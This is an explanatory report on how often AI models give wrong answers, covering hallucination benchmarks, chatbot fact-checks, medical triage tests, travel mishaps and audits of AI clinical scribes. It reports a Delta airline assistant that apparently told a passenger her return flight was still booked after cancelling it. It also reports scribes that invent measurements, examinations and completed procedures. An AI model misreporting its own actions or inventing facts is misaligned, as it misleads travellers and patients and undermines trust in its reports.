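Up to September, models improved mostly by storing more facts. Claude Fable 5.1 gave about half as many wrong answers as GPT-5 had ten months earlier, but when it lacked the right answer, it still gave a wrong one nearly three times in four. If it had guessed as readily as GPT-5, its share of wrong answers would have been about 27 per cent instead of 24. This fits the argument by Yona and colleagues that most progress has come from storing more facts.

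Gemini 4 Carbon is an exception. It gave 14 per cent fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1, but only about a fifth as many wrong ones. About 7 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong, against 24 per cent for Fable. The model that Yona and colleagues simulated had to withhold about half of its correct answers for a similar reduction in error rate. The comparison is rough, because Carbon and Fable are different models and nobody has published what Carbon would score if it answered everything. But it suggests that Carbon is better than the simulated model at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

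A low hallucination rate alone is a poor reason to choose a model. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost every question, had the lowest rate in the September ranking, at 1 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4 per cent, but its index was not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

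Artificial Analysis also counts the results towards its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of overall ability. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 per cent of the index, and another 5 per cent depends on how often the model declines, rather than answering wrongly, when it doesn't give the right answer. A model that gets 60 per cent right, gets 5 per cent wrong and declines the rest earns 10.4 of the 15 available points. If it guessed at everything it had declined and got a fifth of those guesses right, its accuracy would rise to 67 per cent, but it would earn only 6.7 points. At least one mainstream ranking therefore now penalises this kind of blind guessing, roughly as Kalai and colleagues asked.

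### One model, several error rates

Published error rates often differ because researchers divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. In the SimpleQA tests by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was wrong on 21 per cent of all questions, 25 per cent of those it either got wrong or declined to answer, and 57 per cent of those it tried to answer. Someone could call any of these its hallucination rate. For o4-mini, which almost never declined to answer, the same three figures are 77, 97 and 79 per cent.

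The SimpleQA paper suggested subtracting a penalty for wrong answers, and Jackson and colleagues based their AA-Omniscience index on that suggestion. The two tests also give similar results for GPT-5. Its SimpleQA results in the February 2026 experiment correspond to a hallucination rate of about 86 per cent by the AA-Omniscience definition.

A model's error rate also depends on whether one counts claims or whole replies. AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA grade one short answer at a time, but an ordinary chatbot reply may contain twenty separate claims. If each claim has a 2 per cent chance of being false, and the errors are independent, about 33 per cent of such replies contain at least one false claim. A developer could truthfully report either figure as the model's error rate.

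Developers' own figures need the same care. OpenAI's 33 per cent hallucination rate for o3, for instance, came from questions about people. A rate for the same model on summaries of supplied documents would instead measure how often it departs from those documents, and a model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

### Hard questions and daily use

AA-Omniscience doesn't measure how often chatbots mislead people in everyday use, because its makers chose questions that models tend to get wrong and remove those that become easy as models improve. The average error rate therefore depends partly on their choices, and would stay well above zero even if models made almost no mistakes on common questions.

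The share of wrong answers equals the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model doesn't get right. If everyday questions are much easier than those on the test, that second share is smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers 97 per cent of everyday questions correctly and has GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81 per cent. It would get 2.4 per cent of them wrong, compared with 49 per cent on the test. With Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11 per cent, the figure would be 0.3 per cent. Both estimates assume that a model guesses as readily on everyday questions as on expert ones, which may not be true.

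Other differences from the test could make errors more or less common in daily use. Many chatbots can search the web, which should reduce errors of recall. But few users begin by telling a chatbot that they would prefer no answer to a wrong one, as the test does. AA-Omniscience also has few questions about facts that change from day to day (fewer than 2 per cent of the original questions had answers that first became public in 2025), so a model could score 100 and still give a traveller the wrong gate.

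The test is also limited to questions in English, and many of its sources come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries. GPT-5 wrote and filtered the original questions, which may have favoured OpenAI's models in ways that are hard to detect.

### Chatbots and online rumours

The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact has tested models on claims that people were sharing. From February 2026, whenever its reporters were about to publish a fact check, they wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. They put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models before publication and again afterwards. In the first five months they identified 39 major errors.

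ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Several models said a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv. After Full Fact published its articles, the models often corrected themselves, sometimes citing those articles, so at least some of them could look things up. Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

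Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. One error can include wrong replies from several models, since a picture that three models got wrong appears once in the list. The questions were about claims that a fact-checker had judged worth debunking, which makes them much harder than average, and more than 30 of the 39 errors involved pictures or video. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves, and a model that can't open a link has little information to answer from.

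Both OpenAI and Google also complained that the test used developer channels rather than the apps most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them later. That retest is weaker evidence because Full Fact's articles were online by then for the models to find. But the tested models were older than the leading models of autumn 2026. The results show that chatbots have confidently confirmed false news, but they don't measure how often the newest ones do.

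### Missed diagnoses

Cortico, a Canadian company that sells software to clinics, runs a test called MedSafe-Dx, in which a model reads a simulated patient's case and decides whether it needs prompt attention. *AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem* (Van Oyen, 2026) reports results for 20 models on 900 cases. Fixed rules, rather than a second model, score the replies.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest. It missed 12 of the 640 serious cases, or about 2 per cent, and wrongly escalated 28 per cent of the benign ones. Its lead was too small to distinguish it from the next four models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, missed 316 serious cases.

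The best models miss few serious cases on average, but they miss many cases of pancreatic cancer. GPT-6 Astra missed 14 serious cases, and 11 of them were among the 25 cases of pancreatic cancer. It missed 44 per cent of those but only about 0.5 per cent of the other serious cases. GPT-6.1 Sol also missed 11 of the 25. A clinic that knew only the overall rate of 2 per cent would have no reason to take special care with patients who might have pancreatic cancer.

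A missed case in this test is an error of judgement about what the symptoms mean. The model need not have stated a false fact, so the 2 per cent is not a measure of how often models invent things in clinical notes. The cases are also artificial, and their labels are based on the general severity of each disease, not on clinicians' judgements of how urgent each case was. Van Oyen, Cortico's chief executive, expects real patients to be harder for the models, but the test can't establish that. He also discloses that Cortico's own intake software does the kind of triage that MedSafe-Dx measures, that its assistant for clinicians runs on an OpenAI model, and that three of the four highest-scoring models were used to build the current version. The test set and scoring code are public, so others can check the results.

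### Newer, larger and dearer models

Newer models make fewer factual errors on the same questions, but not because they guess less. GPT-5.5 answered far more questions correctly than GPT-5 and gave fewer wrong answers overall, 37 per cent against 49. But when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer 86 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for GPT-5. Someone who asks mostly about obscure subjects could have found the newer model less trustworthy.

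In the MedSafe-Dx results, the six highest-scoring models improved on the older GPT-5.2 by raising fewer false alarms. GPT-5.2 missed 2 per cent of serious cases and escalated 40 per cent of benign ones. The six models missed a similar share of serious cases but escalated 27 to 29 per cent of benign ones.

Among models whose parameter counts are public, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis' overall ranking but badly on AA-Omniscience. In the launch results, which are also in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement, the best model varied by subject: Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

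Price is a weak guide to how well a model does on these tests. Jackson and colleagues found that models which cost more to run tended to have a higher index, but with large exceptions. The small, cheap Claude 4.5 Haiku scored above GPT-5 at high effort with less than half as many correct answers, because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. On MedSafe-Dx, running all 900 cases cost $0.46 with GPT-6 Luna and $21.97 with GPT-6 Astra. Each missed 14 serious cases, and their overall scores were too close to show which was better.

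## Facts that change: gates, timetables and entry rules

Any AI model, expensive or cheap, has to look up today's gate for a flight. To answer "which gate does my flight leave from?", the assistant has to search, reach a page or feed that lists the flight, get a recent copy, read the right entry and, ideally, say how old the information is. It can fail at any of these steps, and its reply will usually sound just as confident when it does.

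### From the question to the gate

An assistant with a search tool doesn't use it for every question. It can say who wrote *Emma* from memory but always needs to look up a gate, and many questions fall somewhere between. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) labels 4,031 questions by how often their answers change, and reports that models struggle to decide when to look something up if the question gives no explicit signal. The need to search can also depend on circumstances, since a country's entry rules may stay the same for years and then change every week during an epidemic. Without a search, the model can only guess at current facts, and it might give a gate that appeared near that flight number in its training text.

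The assistant faces the same decision later in the conversation, when it already has a gate in its context and could repeat it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) studies whether agents (models that operate software tools) call a tool again as time passes. The tools range from one that looks up tax brackets to ones that check airport security waits and search live flights. The paper describes the agents' decisions as misaligned with people's sense of time.

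Even when the assistant searches, it may reach the wrong page. Airlines use the same flight number day after day, so a query without a date can bring up yesterday's departure. A good query can also fail if older pages rank above the current one.

The page may also be out of date. Search engines store copies of pages, and an assistant may read one of these copies, or only the short extract shown in the search results. In *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026), every model tested ran more searches than it opened pages. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches and 0.6 page visits per question. An extract may well include the gate but omit the time of the last update.

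Next, the assistant has to pick the right row from a list that may include several flights to the same city. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) describes a similar task in which models had a train timetable and had to find the last train that would reach Cambridge before sunset. With sunset at 19:01, Qwen3 30B chose a train that arrived at 19:35. With sunset at 17:48, Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose one that arrived at 14:43, then mentioned another that arrived at 16:43 and noted that this was still before sunset.

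Even the right timetable entry can contain more than one time for the same departure. *FI-TW* (2026), a dataset on Finnish train delays, draws on a public feed with fields for the scheduled time, a live estimate, the source of that estimate, whether the train is cancelled, and the version of the timetable entry. An assistant that read only the scheduled time could report it correctly and miss that the train was cancelled. With the other fields, it could report the cancellation and tell the traveller whether a time was scheduled or estimated.

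### A gate change, minute by minute

Suppose that the traveller's flight leaves at 15:05.

| Time | Event | Gate on the airport's board | Gate in the stored copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:05 | The airport posts the gate | B22 | – |
| 13:10 | A search engine stores the airport's page | B22 | B22 |
| 13:40 | The airline moves the flight | B41 | B22 |
| 14:00 | The traveller asks her assistant | B41 | B22 |
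| 14:35 | Boarding begins | B41 | B22 |

At 14:00 the assistant searches, finds the stored copy, reads the right row and answers, "Your flight leaves from gate B22." The answer matches the stored copy but is wrong. A stronger model would have read the same gate from that copy. The assistant could have truthfully said, "The airport's page listed B22 at 13:10," which would have given her a reason to check a departure board.

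A live feed queried at 14:00 returns gate B41. If the airline changes the gate at 14:20 and the traveller asks again at 14:25, an assistant that reuses the 14:00 result will give the wrong gate despite having access to live data.

Stale copies are usually right, which makes the problem hard to notice. Suppose one flight in ten changes gate once, at a random moment in the two hours before departure. The chance that a flight changes gate in the 50 minutes between the copy and the question is 0.1 × 50/120, or about 4 per cent. About 96 per cent of travellers would get the right gate from an old page and have no reason to doubt the next answer.

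### Documented cases

There seems to be no well-sourced report of a chatbot giving a wrong gate number. The documented airport cases concern a checkpoint and a closure. In most travel cases, there is no published record of what the chatbot searched for or read, so the failed step has to be inferred from the answer.

The Dallas-Fort Worth case of June 2026 looks like a failure to get current information. Gemini's reply to the diverted passenger began "According to the latest information" but didn't say what time that information was from. The journalist in the next seat, who wrote the account for KSFR, typed "DFW ground stop" into Google and scrolled past the AI-generated results. The first result below them was a Federal Aviation Administration page showing the ground stop. Gemini may have used an older page, or none at all. The journalist is the only witness, but she saw both screens, and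 a flight attendant announced the ground stop seconds later.

At Montreal airport, chatbots had trouble applying the facts. The blogger 0x4d44 asked ChatGPT 4o which checkpoint to use for gate C73 without mentioning the destination, and none of the chatbots asked for it. ChatGPT gave a definite answer when the blogger supplied the destination in a follow-up question, but suggested that the gate itself was wrong when the destination was added to the original question. Claude chose checkpoint C even after learning that the flight was international. An airport worker resolved the question, and the blogger lost ten minutes to the detour. The undated post discusses o3, so it can't be earlier than 2025.

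Dana Yao and her husband used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike on Mount Misen, in Japan. They set off at 15:00, the starting time ChatGPT gave them. It also gave 17:30 as the time of the last ropeway car down, but the service had already closed when they got to the station. Slashdot's *What Happens When AI Directs Tourists to Places That Don't Exist?* quotes the BBC's report, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1635* (2026) places the event earlier in 2025, though its exact date is unknown. One Slashdot reader wrote that signs at the ropeway give its hours as 9:00 to 16:00, but nobody has confirmed this. The 17:30 time could have come from another season's timetable, an outdated page or a guess.

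Golden Poppy, a restaurant in Paris, is a clearer example of stale knowledge. According to Afar, ChatGPT confidently described it as the chef Dominique Crenn's restaurant, though it had closed in June 2024. Jake Peters of the travel company Fora explained that many people wrote about the opening in 2023 and few about the restaurant that replaced it. That imbalance can mislead a model even when it searches the web, since most of the pages it finds will also be old.

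A model can also give an entry rule that applies to a different traveller or trip, because the rules depend on nationality and often on the purpose of the visit. In March 2025, ChatGPT told Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, that he didn't need a visa for Chile, and he missed a conference there. The sources disagree about where he was stranded. OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport*, an AI-generated summary in an incident tracker, places him at a Chilean airport. Boston 25 News' *Bad travel advice from AI*, a round-up that came from the betting company Bodog, says he was in Mexico City and couldn't board his flight. Neither account makes clear whether ChatGPT used an old rule, the rule for another nationality or no source at all.

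Lenta.ru's *Туристка воспользовалась советом ChatGPT и застряла на границе двух стран* (2026) describes another visa case, citing the British newspaper *The Sun*. ChatGPT told a traveller, Rita Santos, that she could get a visa at the border between Vietnam and Cambodia. She couldn't, and she spent three hours there and paid an agency 250 dollars for a rushed visa.

In August 2025 the Spanish influencer Mery Caldass asked ChatGPT whether she needed a visa for Puerto Rico. It correctly said no, but Puerto Rico is a United States territory, and travellers who don't need a visa still need an online authorisation called ESTA. NDTV's *ChatGPT's Wrong Advice Leaves Influencer Couple Stranded At Airport* reports that airline staff refused to let Caldass and her partner board without one. Your Mileage May Vary's *Influencer Used ChatGPT for Travel Advice & Wound Up Missing Her Flight* argues, more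 accurately than NDTV's headline, that ChatGPT hadn't given enough advice. Caldass needed to know what documents the airline would ask for, but she had asked only about a visa. If her account of the exchange is complete, ChatGPT left out the ESTA but said nothing false, and a test that graded only its "no" would have marked it correct.

Two tourists in Peru were about to hike to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which doesn't exist, on a chatbot's recommendation when a tour operator, Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, came across them. According to Boston 25 News, they had paid 160 dollars and would have been at an altitude of about 4,000 metres without oxygen or a phone signal. A search for the canyon would probably have found no reliable page, and the chatbot should then have withdrawn the suggestion. The story is based on Gongora Meza's recollection, and the accounts don't identify the chatbot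 or the tourists.

### Why cases can't give a rate

The canyon incident looks like several incidents because it appears in the BBC's report, on Slashdot, in the Boston 25 News round-up and in a Digital Trends article that cites the OECD's tracker. Similarly, two of the three reports in the AI Incident Database's entry on Mount Misen are the BBC's article and a Brazilian newspaper's version of it.

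People report errors that strand them but rarely report correct answers, such as the right closing time. Many smaller errors also go unnoticed. For example, a traveller who never visits a recommended bar won't learn that it doesn't exist. The number of reported cases also depends on how many people use each product, so ChatGPT's frequent appearance in these stories doesn't show that it is less accurate than Gemini or Claude.

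Surveys can show what share of people reported an error, but not what share of answers were wrong. KVIA's *Survey* (2026) covers a study by Greetwell, a travel concierge company, in which one in six travellers who used AI said that it had recommended a place, tour or activity that wasn't real. If each traveller had received 50 recommendations, and errors were independent, a false-recommendation rate of under 0.4 per cent would produce that result. With five recommendations each, the rate would have to be about 3.6 per cent. Respondents may have missed some inventions and mistaken some closed businesses for inventions. Greetwell also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells human help with travel.

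### How much search helps

Controlled tests compare a model's answers to the same questions with and without search. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions with changing answers from three existing datasets. Zhang and colleagues used 200 questions about news events from November and December 2025, and allowed each model up to five searches and five page visits.

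| Model | Test | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Hu and colleagues | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hu and colleagues | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hu and colleagues | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Zhang and colleagues | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Zhang and colleagues | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Zhang and colleagues | 20.5% | 60.5% |

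The remaining errors are large despite the large gains, though newer models have since come out and may do better. Models without search got some of the news questions right by inference. When asked which American agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, for instance, several correctly inferred that it was the CIA from the agency's long history of covert operations abroad.

The search tool matters as much as the model. GPT-5.4 answered 70.1 per cent of Hu and colleagues' questions correctly with OpenAI's own web search, but 36.1 per cent with the search engine DuckDuckGo, which is worse than it did without searching. Most of the questions refer to 2025, and GPT-5.4's training data run to August of that year, so poor search results may have replaced correct answers it had learned in training. In the news test, GPT-5.2 rose from 74 to 90 per cent when it used OpenAI's official search service instead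 of the researchers' set-up, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82 to 40 per cent with Anthropic's. The researchers couldn't control how much searching the official services did, and could only speculate about the causes.

More searching doesn't always help. Every model that Zhang and colleagues tested was more accurate with a limit of seven searches than with a limit of one, and they conclude that accuracy rises consistently over that range. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 peaked at 82 per cent with five searches and fell to 67 per cent with seven.

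Hu and colleagues also traced where GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro went wrong. They checked whether the search results contained the evidence needed for the answer. If they did, the researchers gave the model only that evidence and asked again. A second wrong answer meant the model couldn't interpret the evidence. If the model answered correctly, they put the other search results back, and a wrong answer then meant those results had distracted it.

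In 89 per cent of the GPT-5.4 failures reviewed, the model had the right evidence and still answered wrongly. In 28 per cent, its search had missed some of the evidence (a failure can count towards both figures). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 100 and 23 per cent. The percentages are rough, since GPT-5.4 answered only 43 questions wrongly, but the gap between the two causes is wide. On questions like these, finding a good page is less of a problem than choosing it over the others.

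The researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of documents to test which pages mislead a model. Its accuracy was 71 per cent with only the right documents and 65 per cent when they added outdated ones. Accuracy fell to 56 per cent when the set also included pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the whole world. The researchers had favoured recent pages of this kind, so a model couldn't succeed just by choosing the newest. A search for a gate can return similar pages, such as a recent one about tomorrow's flight with the same number.

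False pages hurt accuracy more. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy was 43 per cent when the documents included fabricated ones and old ones with new dates, and it fell to 34 per cent when the researchers also hid the web addresses. Asking the model to judge every document before answering raised accuracy from 43 to 58 per cent, so it could spot many of the bad pages when told to look. The same instruction didn't help when the only distractors were outdated pages. The models relied heavily on date labels, and swapping the dates of correct and outdated documents lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points.

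The answer keys in these tests also became outdated. Hu and colleagues examined errors in the keys and found that in 76 per cent of cases the correct answer had changed since the key was written, so some answers marked wrong were correct.

Neither test covers facts that change as quickly as an airport gate assignment. Zhang and colleagues left out questions whose answers might change, and Hu and colleagues used questions whose answers typically change over days or weeks. Hu and colleagues say that information that changes by the minute needs specialised tools rather than general web search.

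### Live data and maps

Airlines have begun to provide such tools. *Southwest Adds ChatGPT Plug-In* (Vasile, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Southwest's customers could look up its flight times and fares inside ChatGPT. A direct connection avoids relying on search rankings and, if the airline's data are current, on old copies. However, it covers only the data the airline supplies, and the model still has to use it and read the result correctly.

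Developers can write these decisions into the model's instructions. The instructions in *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a test of travel assistants, require the model to look up schedules, prices and opening hours whenever a tool can provide them. If the tool is unavailable or returns nothing, the model may give an estimate but must label it "estimated / non-real-time". Under this rule, the traveller in the constructed example could still have been given an old gate, but any guess would have been labelled as an estimate.

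The evidence on maps is mostly anecdotal. Afar describes a woman who asked ChatGPT for a campervan route from North Carolina to Minnesota with less than six hours of driving a day. ChatGPT told her to drive across Lake Michigan. Gemini can use Google Maps, which evidently helped it route her around the lake, but it still included a day with more driving than she had asked for.

Distance is also a poor measure of difficulty. In July 2026, rescuers used a helicopter to fetch two Lithuanian hikers from a mountain face in Poland. Digital Trends, citing Cybernews, reports that ChatGPT had suggested a shortcut that required climbing experience, which neither hiker had.

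An AI assistant with live access can also misreport what it has just done. Delta's Concierge, an assistant in the airline's app, can see a customer's bookings and cancel flights. In August 2026 a passenger, Colleen McCarthy, asked it to cancel her flight from New York to Los Angeles and keep the return. It replied that the return "remains booked", but the refund record she posted lists both flights. View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026) suggests that the assistant, or the system behind it, cancelled the whole ticket and that the reply described what she had asked for rather than what had happened. This is the blogger's guess, and the story relies on McCarthy's posts. If the guess is right, the assistant would have needed to check the booking again after the cancellation to avoid the false reply.

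The KSFR journalist uses chatbots differently when facts are changing quickly. She asks them where to find the information, then opens the page herself.

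## Invented entries in clinical notes

AI scribes sometimes enter a value in a clinical note for a measurement nobody took. If nobody took a patient's temperature this morning, the note should leave the entry blank or say "not taken". A traveller can check her gate on a departures board, but there is no recorded temperature to check an invented one against.

### From the conversation to the note

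*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Suki, a commercial AI scribe, produces a note. Its authors were all affiliated with the company that makes Suki. The software retrieves information about the patient and the appointment from the electronic health record, and speech recognition transcribes the recorded conversation. A language model then uses this material to write a structured note suited to the doctor's specialty. The doctor is supposed to check and edit the note before it enters the record.

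An error can arise at any of these steps. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues ran through commercial scribes, the clinician prescribed Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, and the note listed cetirizine, an antihistamine. The names sound alike, so the speech recognition may have confused them, but the language model could also have made the switch, and only the vendor could tell which one did.

The model's instructions usually include a template that lists the note's headings. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) print several templates in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They all worked at Tortus AI, where they tested the templates. One follows the common SOAP layout: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician measures or observes), assessment and plan. The objective part has separate lines for vital signs (such as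 blood pressure and temperature), the physical examination and test results.

If a template has the line "Temperature:" and nobody took the patient's temperature, the model still has to put something after the colon. In the notes it learned from, a number probably followed that word nearly every time, since a doctor who didn't take a temperature has little reason to write the heading. "37.0°C" is therefore a likely continuation, unless the transcript and the instructions make "not taken" more likely. This explanation follows from how language models produce text, but nobody seems to have traced the process inside a commercial scribe.

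Some slots in a note are less obvious than a heading with a colon. Notes often open with a phrase like "a 32-year-old woman", which requires an age and a sex, and the writer then needs the sex again to choose pronouns in almost every sentence. One scribe used that exact phrase for a patient who had given his name as John Smith. Software that files notes automatically may also need an entry in every field. In some of Tortus AI's experiments, the model had to fill in a fixed form and write "[NOT MENTIONED]" wherever the transcript lacked the information.

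*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models fill gaps. The researchers gave GPT-4 the notes from 100 emergency visits, with identifying details blanked out, and asked for discharge summaries that added nothing to the notes. Reviewers found invented information in 42 of the summaries. The most common type, 15 of 48 inventions, was text that GPT-4 had supplied for a blanked-out passage. One summary said that a patient with a migraine "was diagnosed with vertigo, likely due to a stroke". Another 27 inventions were follow-up appointments, medication plans or advice about when to return, all of which a discharge summary normally contains. GPT-4 is an old model and was summarising text, not a conversation, but it invented content both where its source had gaps and where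 readers would expect an entry.

There is little evidence on the effect of the templates. Fox and colleagues tested one scribe with a detailed template and a short one, and found almost the same number of errors per note (0.45 and 0.46). If every extra heading produced extra errors, the detailed template should have produced more. But that count covers all kinds of errors, including omissions. Nobody seems to have compared notes from the same scribe with and without a particular field.

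### The audit of three scribes

*One note in three*, a preprint released in August 2026, is the most detailed public account of the errors commercial AI scribes make. Its authors work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, but they did not use any of its products to measure the errors.

In 57 of the 142 consultations, real British clinicians saw actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated outpatient visits from the United States. The researchers wrote the remaining 40, and in 30 of these they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C listened to the audio. Scribe A received the transcript and wrote two notes per consultation, one for each template. One consultation is missing for A and B, which leaves 565 notes.

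Claude Opus 5 then went through every note twelve times. In each of eleven passes it looked for one type of error, such as a wrong dose or an invented fact, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. For each of these, Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately read the whole note and transcript, with instructions to refute the proposed error if they defensibly could. An error counted if both models upheld it, or if only one did and a third model, GPT-5.4, also upheld it.

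About one in ten candidates survived, or 618. Several passes could find the same mistake, so the researchers had a model group the duplicates, which left about 265 distinct errors. These were in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6).

That figure includes errors other than inventions. Additions, such as invented names or examinations, made up 29 per cent of the 618 findings. Another 34 per cent were details the scribe got wrong, such as a dose or a date, and 23 per cent were omissions. The rest were misplaced, irrelevant or hard to classify.

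The rate also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43 per cent for the British consultations and 28 per cent for the American ones. The researchers' scripts lowered the overall figure, with rates of 18 per cent for those with planted details and 14 per cent for those without. 21 per cent of Scribe A's notes had at least one error, compared with 40 per cent for Scribe B and 42 per cent for Scribe C. Fox and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the products, because A was given a clean transcript while the others had to process audio.

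The scribes had no patient record to give them a name or sex, and the audit found 93 errors in which they invented a patient's identity. It also found 44 in which a scribe turned a relative time into a calendar date. One patient said a pain had started yesterday, and the scribe counted back from the day of the test and wrote 9 August 2026. In a clinic, counting back this way might have given the correct date.

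Without these two groups, 24.8 per cent of notes still contained an error. Removing 22 per cent of the findings cleared only 37 of the 177 affected notes, because the other 140 contained other errors. Fox and colleagues say that nobody should quote 24.8 per cent as the rate for a scribe connected to patient records. Access to records might not prevent all the errors they removed, and might prevent some they left in.

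### Values, examinations and allergies

One patient took their temperature at home and reported 37°C. The note listed 13.7°C among the vital signs, as though the clinician had measured it. Both the number and its implied source were wrong, and the absurd number makes the error easy to notice. If the note had listed 37.0°C instead, the source would still have been wrong, but a reader would have had no reason to question it.

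Unmeasured or corrupted vital signs were uncommon in the audit, accounting for 13 of the 618 findings, which came from only four consultations. Twelve of the 13 were in Scribe C's notes.

One note also altered a laboratory result, recording a patient's recollection of an HbA1c of about 7.7 per cent as a definite 7.0. Since 7 per cent is a common treatment target, the change could make the patient's diabetes look better controlled than it is. The 21 findings of this kind came from just four consultations, so they document a type of error but don't establish how often it occurs.

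Scribes B and C both recorded physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. The details in such cases may well be true, since they come from the patient, but a later reader will take them for a clinician's observations. The audit has 42 findings like this from ten consultations, which probably represent about 13 distinct errors. Nobody labelled which of the other consultations took place by telephone, so the share of calls that led to an invented examination is unknown.

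Doctors have reported the same problem in their own practices. AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* describes errors collected by the Australian medical insurer Avant, including a neurological examination that never took place and an oral contraceptive prescription that an AI scribe recorded as being for a male patient.

Allergies and medication account for 111 findings, the largest group in the audit. A patient with chest pain answered the question about allergies inaudibly, and Scribe B recorded an allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so this entry could have led someone to withhold it. Another note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. A third halved a paracetamol dose, recording 500 mg up to four times a day when the clinician had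 said up to two 500 mg tablets each time.

Scribes also recorded plans as events that had happened. A clinician intended to arrange an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) through reception, but the note said it had been done in clinic that day. Another clinician offered a choice of two antibiotics, and both appeared as prescriptions. A third proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two scribes recorded the splint as fitted. These errors differ from the invented name "Gemzar" because someone did mention the splint and the electrocardiogram, and the scribes invented only the claim that they had been carried out.

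### Scores that nobody took

There seems to be no well-sourced published case of a scribe entering a score for the PHQ-9, pain or the Glasgow Coma Scale (which rates consciousness from 3 to 15) that nobody had taken. The PHQ-9 score of 14 at the start of this report is hypothetical.

The closest case to an invented PHQ-9 score is the body-mass index of 14.8 that a pre-release version of GPT-4 put into a note without knowing the patient's weight. Both numbers come from applying a fixed rule to other data. But GPT-4 was a general model being tested, not a commercial scribe, and the episode dates from 2023 or earlier. Among the commercial products, the closest case is the home temperature of 13.7°C, though that patient had at least measured something.

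The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that such errors are rare. The audit covered general practice and outpatient visits, where clinicians rarely have reason to use the Glasgow Coma Scale. None of its eleven targeted passes looked specifically for scores, and the vendors' terms prevented Fox and colleagues from publishing the notes. They released descriptions of all 618 findings, so anyone can search those for a score. Other studies sort errors into categories too broad to show whether any of them was an invented score.

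An invented questionnaire score would also closely resemble errors that the audit did find, such as examination findings entered after a telephone call. Both record the result of a procedure that never took place. A scribe could fill in a template's PHQ-9 line with an invented score, just as it could invent findings for an examination line. Guarding against invented scores is reasonable, but nobody can yet say how often they occur.

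### How the reviewer's instructions change the rate

Fox and colleagues tested how much their results depended on how strict the review was. They had Opus 5 judge all 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes again, this time under a more lenient instruction. The model, notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

Under the original instruction, the model had to reject a possible error if it was uncertain or could defend the text as a paraphrase, a normal documentation habit, a justified inference or clinically unimportant. Under the new one, it had to act like someone informally reviewing a note before signing it, and uphold any error a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if the point was minor or arguable.

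| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 alone | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Opus 5 alone | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction moved 902 candidates from rejected to upheld and none the other way. So one could truthfully report an error rate of 28 or 97 per cent for the same scribes and notes, depending on the instruction. The choice of model also matters, since GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Opus 5 under the same strict instruction.

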